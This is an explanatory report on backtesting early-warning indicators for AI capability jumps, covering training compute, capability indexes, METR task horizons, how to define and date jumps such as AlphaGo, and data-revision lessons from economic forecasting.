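# Backtesting AI warning indicators against past capability jumps

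## What it means to backtest a warning indicator

A backtest tests a forecasting rule on events that have already happened. The analyst picks a past date, applies the rule to only the data that existed then, records the prediction, and compares it with what followed. Investors test trading rules this way, and economists test rules meant to warn of banking crises.

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or faster than the earlier trend implied. An indicator is a quantity that may give warning of a jump. It raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold set by a stated rule, and the time between the alarm and the jump is the lead time. A backtest measures how many past jumps an indicator would have flagged, how early, and how often it would have raised a false alarm.

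### Why people want warning, and what they can test

Safeguards take time to build. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reports that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. Planning is even harder when abilities appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

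AI laboratories have their own reasons to want early warning of capability jumps. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders should find and fix software weaknesses before AI with offensive hacking skills becomes widely available, which requires some lead time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that many developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. If a jump occurs between two measurements, those developers will be using safeguards chosen for a less capable model.

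Many researchers worry most about an event with no precedent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less, and it urges policymakers to get a better view of how far that automation has gone. Because such an event has never happened, nobody can check an indicator against it. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that no forecaster has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, because it has not arrived. They use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

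One substitute, proposed by Sarma and colleagues, is to score forecasters on milestones that resolve within six to 24 months, though they caution that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. The other is to use past jumps. Their outcomes are available today, but everyone who designs the test already knows them.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Counts for large models reach 10^25 and beyond, so analysts usually work with the logarithm.

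Compute is worth tracking for two reasons. First, it has moved together with performance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) fitted straight lines from the logarithm of compute to two general measures of capability among leading language models, and each line explained more than 91% of the variation. Second, compute can in principle rise before capability does, because a developer has to assemble the chips and run them before the model exists.

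Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the most robust signals available, but add that compute is necessary for capability, not sufficient. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this requirement has been falling about sixfold a year, though the range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold. Public compute estimates are also becoming scarcer. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 selected systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

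### Benchmarks and the capability index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. It becomes less useful as an indicator once it saturates, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and further progress hardly shows. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023, as Sarma and colleagues recount, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. According to the research group Epoch AI, benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, which is too short for a long trend on any single test.

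A capability index gets round this by estimating one score per model from many benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues use the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D the model scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, at three units 95%, and at four units 98%. The first unit of progress adds 23 points to the score and the fourth adds three, which is saturation in numerical form.

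Models with scores on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. If one model has scores on an easy test and a medium one, and a second model has scores on the medium test and a hard one, the fit can place both models and all three tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they fixed both using one older benchmark, WinoGrande.

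The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the same formula on a different numerical scale. Its record in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch AI has also changed how it computes the index. Barry argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Changes to the method can alter old models' scores, which is one of several kinds of data revision that a backtest has to undo.

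Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the index predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. A jump in only one skill might barely change C.

### Task horizons

The task horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it.

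Kwa and colleagues, at the evaluation nonprofit METR, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Then they ran each model about eight times per task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

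Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h and β are estimated separately for each model. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and β sets how steeply. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% task horizon. On a graph, it is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and we use natural logarithms and β = 1 for simplicity, the formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. This is close to what Kwa and colleagues found in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days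 on average (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of success, on average, across tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks faster than people do, and their chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

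Time horizon measurements also hit a ceiling when the test suite lacks long enough tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update in November that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

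### Four past jumps

The cases for the backtest span twelve years.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, programs competed in an annual contest to classify images from it. In autumn 2012, a neural network now known as AlexNet won by a wide margin.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, but the result only became public in January 2016. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes one of AlphaGo's moves in that match as an early sign of machine creativity.

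In a May 2020 paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model that could attempt many language tasks after seeing only a few examples in its prompt.

Reasoning models are language models trained explicitly to work through a problem in steps before answering. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) traces this kind of training back to OpenAI's o1, whose preview came out on 12 September 2024.

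### The steps of a backtest

The analyst first defines what counts as a jump and determines the date it happened. They then specify the indicator and its alarm rule, including the threshold and how soon after an alarm a jump must follow for the alarm to count. The analyst should write all of this down before anyone looks at the results.

The third step is to freeze the data. For each past date, the rule may use only that date's data vintage, which is the dataset as it stood then, without later additions or corrections. *ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents judge research directions, does this strictly. Each agent gets the literature up to a cutoff date and no web search, and the graders hold back the later papers.

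Then the analyst runs the rule forward through time and scores it. Statisticians call this a pseudo-out-of-sample test because the analyst makes each forecast after its nominal date, using only data from before that date.

Pimpale and colleagues ran a test of this type on 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each forecasting method on the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The best method had a typical error of about eight percentage points on benchmark scores, against about twelve for predicting scores directly from compute. This is useful evidence about ordinary progress but weak evidence about warning. A method can have a small average error and still miss every jump, so a test of warnings has to count alarms. The evidence is also weak because, as they acknowledge,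 their approach leaves out the extra computation that models such as o1 use while answering.

### A worked example

Suppose the best score on a test normally rises by two to four points a year. A jump is any year with a gain of ten points or more. The indicator is the compute used in each year's largest training run. Every 31 December, the rule raises an alarm if that compute is at least five times the previous year's. An alarm counts as correct if the following year is a jump.

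| Year | Growth in compute | Alarm | Score gain in the following year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | no | 3 | correct silence |
| 2 | 3.1× | no | 2 | correct silence |
| 3 | 6.0× | yes | 12 | hit |
| 4 | 2.5× | no | 4 | correct silence |
| 5 | 5.5× | yes | 3 | false alarm |
| 6 | 1.8× | no | 11 | miss |
| 7 | 3.0× | no | 2 | correct silence |
| 8 | 7.2× | yes | 14 | hit |
| 9 | 2.2× | no | 4 | correct silence |
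| 10 | 5.1× | yes | 3 | false alarm |
| 11 | 2.9× | no | 2 | correct silence |
| 12 | 3.4× | no | 4 | correct silence |

Sorting the twelve years by alarm and outcome gives the standard two-by-two table:

| | Jump in the following year | No jump in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 hits | 2 false alarms |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 7 correct silences |

The hit rate is the share of jumps that an alarm preceded, here two of three, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without a coming jump in which the indicator raised an alarm, here two of nine, or 22%. Dividing the false-alarm rate by the hit rate gives the noise-to-signal ratio, about 0.33. Someone who has just heard an alarm will care more about the share of alarms that were followed by a jump, here two of four. In this invented example, an alarm raises the chance of a jump from one in four, the average over all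 twelve years, to one in two.

The score depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to threefold growth catches no more jumps and adds three false alarms. Raising it to sixfold keeps both hits and leaves no false alarms, so an analyst who had already seen the outcomes could easily choose that threshold and report a much better indicator than anyone would have been using at the time.

Measuring lead time requires the same care, because it depends on who had the data and when. If the jump after year 3 came with a model released at the end of May, the alarm of 31 December preceded it by five months. But if the compute figure became public only at the end of March, people outside the laboratory had two months' warning.

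### Warning and detection

All the alarms in the example come before the jump, but many real methods detect a jump soon after it has started. Such a late alarm is more useful after a slope change (a lasting change in the rate of progress) than after a level shift (a one-off step up). Most of the effect of a slope change is still to come, so an alarm three months late leaves time to act, whereas a level shift has already brought the new ability.

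Warning is harder because a jump is, by definition, a departure from the trend in capability, so extending that trend cannot predict it. The information has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a quantity that moves earlier, as people hope training compute does. A steadily rising index might also predict a sudden rise on one particular test. In the formula above, with α = 1, a model line that starts three units below a benchmark's difficulty and gains one unit a year would score 5% at first, then 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% over the next four years. Anyone watching only the benchmark would see the fastest progress in the third and fourth years, even though the index rose at a constant rate.

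Evaluators can measure scores and time horizons only once there is a model to test. Each METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not measure every release. Outside evaluators usually start after the developer has had the model in-house for some time.

Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated capability scores in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. They fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint (the date at which the fitted trend changes) and declared an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first. When noise was moderate and all models sped up together, the method found the change within two to three months. On simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one record in four contained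 a real acceleration and the method never missed one, slightly more than half of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

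## Deciding what counts as a capability jump and when it happened

Counting hits and misses in a backtest requires a dated list of jumps. In the invented example above, a jump was any year with a gain of at least ten points. Real records are shorter and messier, and two careful people can disagree about whether the same result was a jump.

### Years of progress at the old rate

The most systematic attempt to measure jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by the research group AI Impacts. To learn how likely AI is to advance abruptly, the group searched the history of other technologies, from pyramids to superconductors, for abrupt advances. It calls these advances discontinuities and measures each by how many years earlier it came than the previous trend implied.

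AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. The analyst picks a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and collects the best known value at each date. The analyst then decides which stretch of the record to use as the earlier trend and whether it looks linear or exponential. The old rate is the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch, and the size of the jump follows from it:

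years ahead = (new value − last value) ÷ old rate per year − years since the last value

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

Suppose the record score on a test was 60% in year 0, 63% in year 2 and 68% in year 4, an average rise of two points a year. In year 6 a new system scores 90%. At the old rate, that 22-point gain would have taken 11 years. It took two, so the result is nine years ahead of the trend. An analyst who started the trend in year 2 would calculate an old rate of 2.5 points a year and a jump of only about seven years.

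Subtracting the elapsed time matters when progress is uneven. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes all the progress expected over that time at once, the formula gives zero.

AI Impacts calls a result a substantial discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of trend and a large one if it is at least a hundred, so the invented result just misses. Many results that pass are still unremarkable because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to give a reliable trend. A researcher therefore judges, without a statistical test, whether each new point clearly departs from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the discontinuity robust if it does.

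Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities from 63 events. Twenty of the discontinuities were robust. Ten of the events produced a robust discontinuity equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one metric. AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound on how often technology jumps in general.

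The collection includes two records of AI performance, and neither contains a substantial discontinuity. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in the ImageNet contest, where AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of a trend that was only two years old.

Ten years of progress is a very high threshold for an AI capability jump. Epoch AI puts the pace of leading models without reasoning training at six points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a single model would have to gain more than 60 points to meet it. By Epoch AI's scores, the total gain from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 was about 35 points. A backtest on AI needs a threshold of perhaps one to three years, and jumps of that size are much harder to tell from noise.

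### Level shifts, slope changes and famous events

Nuclear weapons are the clearest level shift in AI Impacts' collection. The energy they released per unit of weight was about seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend for explosives.

Land speed records show a slope change. No record was as much as ten years ahead of a single straight line through all of them, but the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. Some episodes combine a level shift with a slope change. In 1987 a new superconductor raised the highest working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for both in AI by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, so the reasoning-model line can start higher and climb faster.

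AI Impacts' formula handles slope changes badly because it measures one step at a time. Suppose progress on a test permanently speeds up from two points a year to eight. If a new record comes out every year, the first one after the change represents four years of progress at the old rate, which puts it three years ahead of trend. If records come out every four years, the first one represents 16 years of progress and is 12 years ahead. The acceleration is the same, but only the second case produces a substantial discontinuity. AI developers release models often, so a backtest that relied on this formula alone could miss an important acceleration. It could also count one twice, since AI Impacts generally waits for two unusually large steps in a row before it adopts a faster trend.

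Other famous events were not jumps on the metric people would expect. Penicillin transformed medicine, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis. An event can also be a jump on one metric but not on another. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective, so someone tracking destructive power per dollar might have recorded no jump in 1945.

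Whether an AI advance counts as a jump also depends on the metric. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts list of technologies worth checking, which includes Go programs' playing strength "adjusted for hardware". A program that plays far better on far more hardware shows a jump in unadjusted playing strength but may not show one after the adjustment. The unadjusted figure is probably more useful to people who worry about what AI can do, and the adjusted figure to people who study algorithms.

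The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve that also fits the earlier ships.

### The choice of vertical axis

People who agree on a metric still have to choose a scale. The table below shows the jump on the invented test from earlier, calculated on several scales. It also includes hypothetical task horizons of 10, 20 and 80 minutes for the same systems.

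| Scale | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 68% | 90% | 9 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 42 |
| Logit (logarithm of the odds) | 0.41 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 15 |
| Elo rating, with the test as the opponent | 70 | 131 | 382 | 15 |
| Task horizon in minutes | 10 | 20 | 80 | 22 |
| Task horizon in doublings since year 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

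The logit is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. It reverses the S-shaped curve in the capability index, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Elo ratings come from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If each test question counts as a game against the test, the Elo rating is the logit in different units, so both give the same jump. A rating from real games also depends on the opponents.

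With a ten-year threshold, four of these scales show a jump and the other two do not, even though the systems are the same in every row.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is no clean way to measure the size of a capability jump. A higher score is usually evidence of a better model, but it does not show how much better. Whether two steps on a capability index are equal depends partly on the formula that analysts chose. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve in their index with a straight line cut off at both ends, the line fitted the data about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). On the same index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse data on the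 older models may explain this, whereas Lewis thinks the sizes of the steps are essentially a product of the modelling assumptions.

Task horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis finds the results just as strange if capability is proportional to minutes. When the horizon doubles every six months, the latest seven months always add more minutes than all earlier history combined, so every seven-month period would look like the biggest advance ever. On a logarithmic axis, the same record is a straight line with no jumps.

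The objection that scores only rank models, and don't measure the distances between them, applies to any definition of a jump, because calling a step unusually large means comparing its size with the sizes of earlier steps. If the objection is right, an analyst could rescale the axis so that every past record lay on a straight line, and there would be no jumps.

One commenter on Lewis's essay replies that temperature has the same difficulty. Different physical ways of measuring it give scales that match at the points where people make them agree but differ in between, and it is not obvious that the kelvin scale is the only correct one. People settled on a convention, and it is useful. Epoch AI defends its index similarly. The units are arbitrary (it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), but Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and it holds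 that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis grants that people can roughly rank the sizes of large gaps, and that some scales are closer to the truth than others.

A backtest seems to need only a consistent way to sort results into jumps and non-jumps. A convention can supply that even if it does not capture the true size of a change in capability. The analyst has to fix the convention in advance, as with the alarm threshold. It also helps to require that a result qualify as a jump on two reasonable scales, because a jump that disappears on a logarithmic scale is a poor test of a warning system.

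### Which date to use

Once a result qualifies, it still needs a date, and there are usually several to choose from. AlphaGo's possible dates, for example, are months apart.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 between 5 and 9 October 2015, in a match that Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes as held behind closed doors. Manning recalls in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that DeepMind told him what the event was only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported the result in *Nature* on 28 January 2016. The match against Lee Sedol, which brought much wider public attention, followed in March.

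Now suppose an indicator had raised an alarm on 31 December 2015.

| Date of the jump | When | The alarm of 31 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Private match against Fan Hui | 5–9 October 2015 | 12 weeks late |
| Publication in *Nature* | 28 January 2016 | 4 weeks early |
| Match against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | at least 2 months early |

The same alarm counts as a miss using the first date and a hit using either of the other two. AlphaGo may also have had the capability before the October match revealed it. Before inviting Fan Hui, DeepMind had run a tournament in which AlphaGo won all but one of 500 games against other leading programs, according to Google's *AlphaGo*.

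A jump can also be dated by a language model's release, but a model may have more than one release date. The full version of o1 came out in December 2024, about three months after the preview. An analyst can instead fit a breakpoint to the performance data, but the result depends on the series. Epoch AI dates the 2024 acceleration to April on its own index and to October on METR's task horizons. A breakpoint can also suggest more precision than the data support. Epoch AI acknowledges that its detection method assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

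The right date depends on who is supposed to receive the warning. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards during training needs an alarm before the internal result. A government that can act only on public information might reasonably date the jump to its publication. Late dates make an indicator look better, because they lengthen every lead time and turn some late alarms into hits. If AI Impacts knows only that an advance happened between 2010 and 2015, it records the advance in 2015. That is sensible for a history of technology, but in a backtest it could overstate the lead time by up to five years.

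### When the jump and the alarm come from the same data

A backtest can also go wrong when the definition of a jump overlaps with the indicator. Suppose a jump is any year in which a capability index gains at least ten points, and the alarm goes off when the index has gained five points since January. An index that rises steadily has to gain five points before it can gain ten, so every jump will have an alarm before it. The hit rate is 100%, but the alarm only detects that the index is already rising quickly that year.

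The overlap can also make an indicator look worse than it is. If the analyst counts a result as a jump only if a compute-based forecast failed to predict it, that forecast will have a hit rate of zero because of how the jumps were selected.

Using two differently named series may not solve the problem. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's task horizon when the index launched. Another commenter on Lewis's essay suspects that the two measures express the same thing in different units. If so, using one to predict a jump in the other is hardly better than using a series to predict itself. Training compute is a more independent indicator of a jump in test scores, because an analyst can estimate it without testing the model.

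### A rule for admitting episodes

The safest course is to have one person decide which episodes count and another test the indicators. The first person could follow a rule like this:

1. List every public series in the field that has at least four records before the result in question. Leave out any series that feeds into the indicator.
2. Choose two scales for each series in advance: the published one and a standard alternative, such as the logit for a percentage or the logarithm for a length of time.
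3. Calculate the years ahead for every new record, including the ones nobody remembers. Admit a level shift if the result is at least two years ahead on both scales and lies further from the trend than any earlier record did. Admit a slope change if the rate at least doubles on both scales and stays there for a year.
4. Date each level shift by the first public evidence of the result, and each slope change by the first public result on the faster trend. Record the internal date as well if it ever comes out, and score the indicator against both.
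5. Freeze the list before anyone runs an indicator.

The two-year threshold and the minimum of four records are arbitrary. A good test would repeat the exercise with thresholds of one and three years and report all the results. The blinding is also imperfect, because anyone who knows the field will recognise the steep fall in image-recognition errors in 2012. Removing the labels, shifting the dates and mixing in series from other technologies would help a little.

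Applied strictly, the rule would exclude some well-known episodes. The 2012 ImageNet result could not qualify on the contest's own record because the contest had run only twice before. It can still serve as a case study, as can AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the first reasoning models. But people remember all four because they were striking, so a hit rate calculated from them alone would have the same selection bias. The rule would probably also admit some jumps that hardly anyone remembers, and any that an indicator gave no warning of should count as misses.

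## Reconstructing what was known at the forecast date

With the list of jumps frozen, the analyst can start generating forecasts. Each one has to match what the rule would have given at the time, and the usual procedure is a loop:

1. Choose an origin, which is the nominal date of the forecast.
2. Keep only the data that people had before that date.
3. Fit the forecasting rule to those data.
4. Forecast a fixed distance ahead and record whether the rule raises an alarm.
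5. Score the result against what happened.
6. Move the origin forward and start again.

Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, ran this loop on American industrial production. They started in January 1989 and moved the origin forward a month at a time until 2009, forecasting growth over the next one, three and six months. Official figures take a month or two to appear, so the data behind each forecast stopped that much earlier than its origin. AI data arrive late too, so the second step should use the date a score or compute estimate became public, not the model's release date.

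The third step applies to everything the analyst estimates, including the alarm threshold. If the threshold is set to capture the top tenth of all values in the series, it depends on values from after the forecast date, even when the trend line does not.

### How much history to keep

An expanding window keeps all the data up to the forecast date, so each fit uses more data than the one before. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest data as it moves. Heij and colleagues used a ten-year rolling window because the economy might have changed during the two decades they studied.

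Suppose an index rises five points a year from year 0 to year 8 and ten points a year after that, reaching 60 in year 10. A straight line fitted to all eleven scores forecasts about 60 for year 11, roughly the same as the year-10 score. A line fitted to the last three scores forecasts 70, which is right if the faster pace continues. But noise affects the shorter window more. If a measurement error makes the year-10 score four points too high, the three-score forecast rises by more than five points, while the eleven-score forecast rises by only about one and a half.

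The window also changes the number of alarms. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever a new record beats the forecast by at least five points. Forecasts fitted to the full history then produce alarms in years 9, 10 and 11, but the three-record window produces one only in year 9, because the later fits include records set at the new pace. The analyst therefore has to fix both the window and the threshold in advance.

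### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

| Design | Data behind each forecast | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample fit | The whole record, including the outcome | The fit already includes the jump |
| Today's data, cut at the origin | Today's dataset without its later rows | The earlier rows still contain later revisions |
| True data vintages | The dataset as it stood at the origin | The analyst still knows what happened |
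| Forecasts recorded live | Whatever the forecaster had at the time | Results take years to accumulate |

Backtesting on today's dataset, cut off at the forecast date, can be very misleading, as economists found when they examined the American index of leading indicators. It looks like a fair test, though, and is much easier than finding old copies of the dataset.

### An index that predicted recessions afterwards

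The US Commerce Department combined series such as new orders, building permits and share prices into one index that was supposed to fall before recessions. In the November 1995 version, the index falls before every recession. *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore 2005) compares this record with the data available at the time. A recession began in November 1973, but the index was still rising in the September 1974 version, and no earlier version had given any warning. The department then changed how it built the index, and the December 1989 version predicts the same recession well. An analyst who took the 1989 file and deleted everything after the autumn of 1973 could wrongly conclude that the index had warned of the recession at the time.

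Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested the index on the provisional and partly revised figures available to forecasters at the time. It performed substantially worse than in earlier tests. The index had considerably improved forecasts of industrial production when tested on revised data, but in Heij and colleagues' summary, this improvement disappeared completely on the original data, and a simple model that used only past production was often the best. For a companion chapter, *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* (1991), Diebold and Rudebusch collected every preliminary, revised and final estimate of the index since 1968, more than 70,000 numbers.

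One of the two kinds of revision was to the underlying figures, which can change for decades. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, tracks estimates of the growth of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 1973. The government first put it at 0.8%. By July 1982 the estimate was −1.3%, and in December 2003 it became −0.2%.

The index's managers also changed its composition, reweighting it and adding or dropping components. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the managers had picked components to fit past recessions. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, reviewed these changes and found that most had ordinary causes, such as a better series becoming available or an old one deteriorating. They also found that the index improved forecasts of a broader measure of economic activity, even with its components as published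 at the time. But they worked for the Conference Board, which had taken over the index, and they acknowledge that its 1996 change of components removed two false signals from the historical record. Whatever the reason for that change, a backtest on the new version would count two fewer false alarms than one on the old version.

An indicator can still be useful when tested on true vintages. Hamilton and Perez-Quiros (1996), in *What Do the Leading Indicators Lead?*, found the index useful for forecasting national output in real time. Heij and colleagues found that from 1989 to 2009 the index reduced the mean squared error of industrial production forecasts by 10 to 15%, but did not improve forecasts of the broader measure. When they converted their forecasts of the broader measure into recession probabilities, every method they tried missed the 2001 recession.

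Revised data can still show whether an indicator tends to move before jumps when analysts measure it as well as they can. Only vintages, the data as they stood at the forecast date, can show whether anyone could have acted on it. A backtest can report both results, and a large gap between them suggests that better measurement might be worth funding.

### A backtest of benchmark forecasts

The test of 38 language models by Pimpale and colleagues, which used an expanding window with three splits, is one of the more careful examples in AI. They first asked how well four quantities predict a model's scores on six benchmarks:

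| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute (logarithm) | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

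PC-1 and Elo require a finished model, so a forecaster has to predict them first. Pimpale and colleagues therefore also tested complete forecasts that start from compute or the release date, this time scoring only the leading models:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

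The release date was the worst of the four predictors in the first test, but it was the starting point of the two best routes in the second. Pimpale and colleagues think it may stand in for both growing compute and improving methods. They also caution that these errors are noisy because each group has few leading models.

The accuracy ranking may need to be reversed for a warning system. The date advances at a constant rate, so a forecast based on it can only continue the trend, whereas compute can rise unusually fast before a jump. An analyst who chose the most accurate method would discard compute, the only input in this test that could have given a warning.

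To keep later information out, Pimpale and colleagues omitted the benchmark they were predicting when they calculated PC-1, because otherwise the answer would have been part of the input. They also recalculated PC-1 for each split using only the data available up to that point. Elo ratings need similar treatment. As Pimpale and colleagues point out, a rating has meaning only within the pool of models that produced it, and a rating from a recent leaderboard can reflect comparisons with models that did not exist at the forecast date.

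Their split uses release dates, though, rather than the dates the scores were published. It is therefore a good test of the second design in the earlier table, but not a test on true vintages.

### Revisions to METR's task horizons

METR's series shows how much it can matter to use data as they stood at the forecast date. METR released the original data in March 2025 and later replaced them with version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 others and moved to different testing software. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days in the original version and 131 days in version 1.1.

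METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the models had not changed. These revisions make the trend steeper because they lower its start and raise its end. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The two trends also use slightly different sets of models.

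A revision like this changes both a forecast's starting point and its growth rate. Extending each trend a year from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 11 hours with the old figures and about 25 hours with the new ones. An alarm set to go off when the doubling time fell below 150 days would go off on version 1.1 but not on version 1.0. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, so METR had already acknowledged uncertainty of this size, but an alarm rule that uses only the central estimate doesn't account for it.

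METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to their tool-use software, and others were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. A series going back to GPT-2 therefore has to combine old figures for early models with new figures for later ones. In METR's combined series, the doubling time since 2019 is still 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. Anyone searching that series for a breakpoint around 2023 could mistake the change in tasks between the old and new figures for an acceleration in AI.

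In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves relating success to task length. A penalty term had pulled each model's slope towards zero, making the curves too shallow. This lengthened the estimated 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. So version 1.1 made recent progress look faster, and the correction partly reversed that. A backtest with an origin in February 2026 should use the uncorrected figures, because those were the ones available then.

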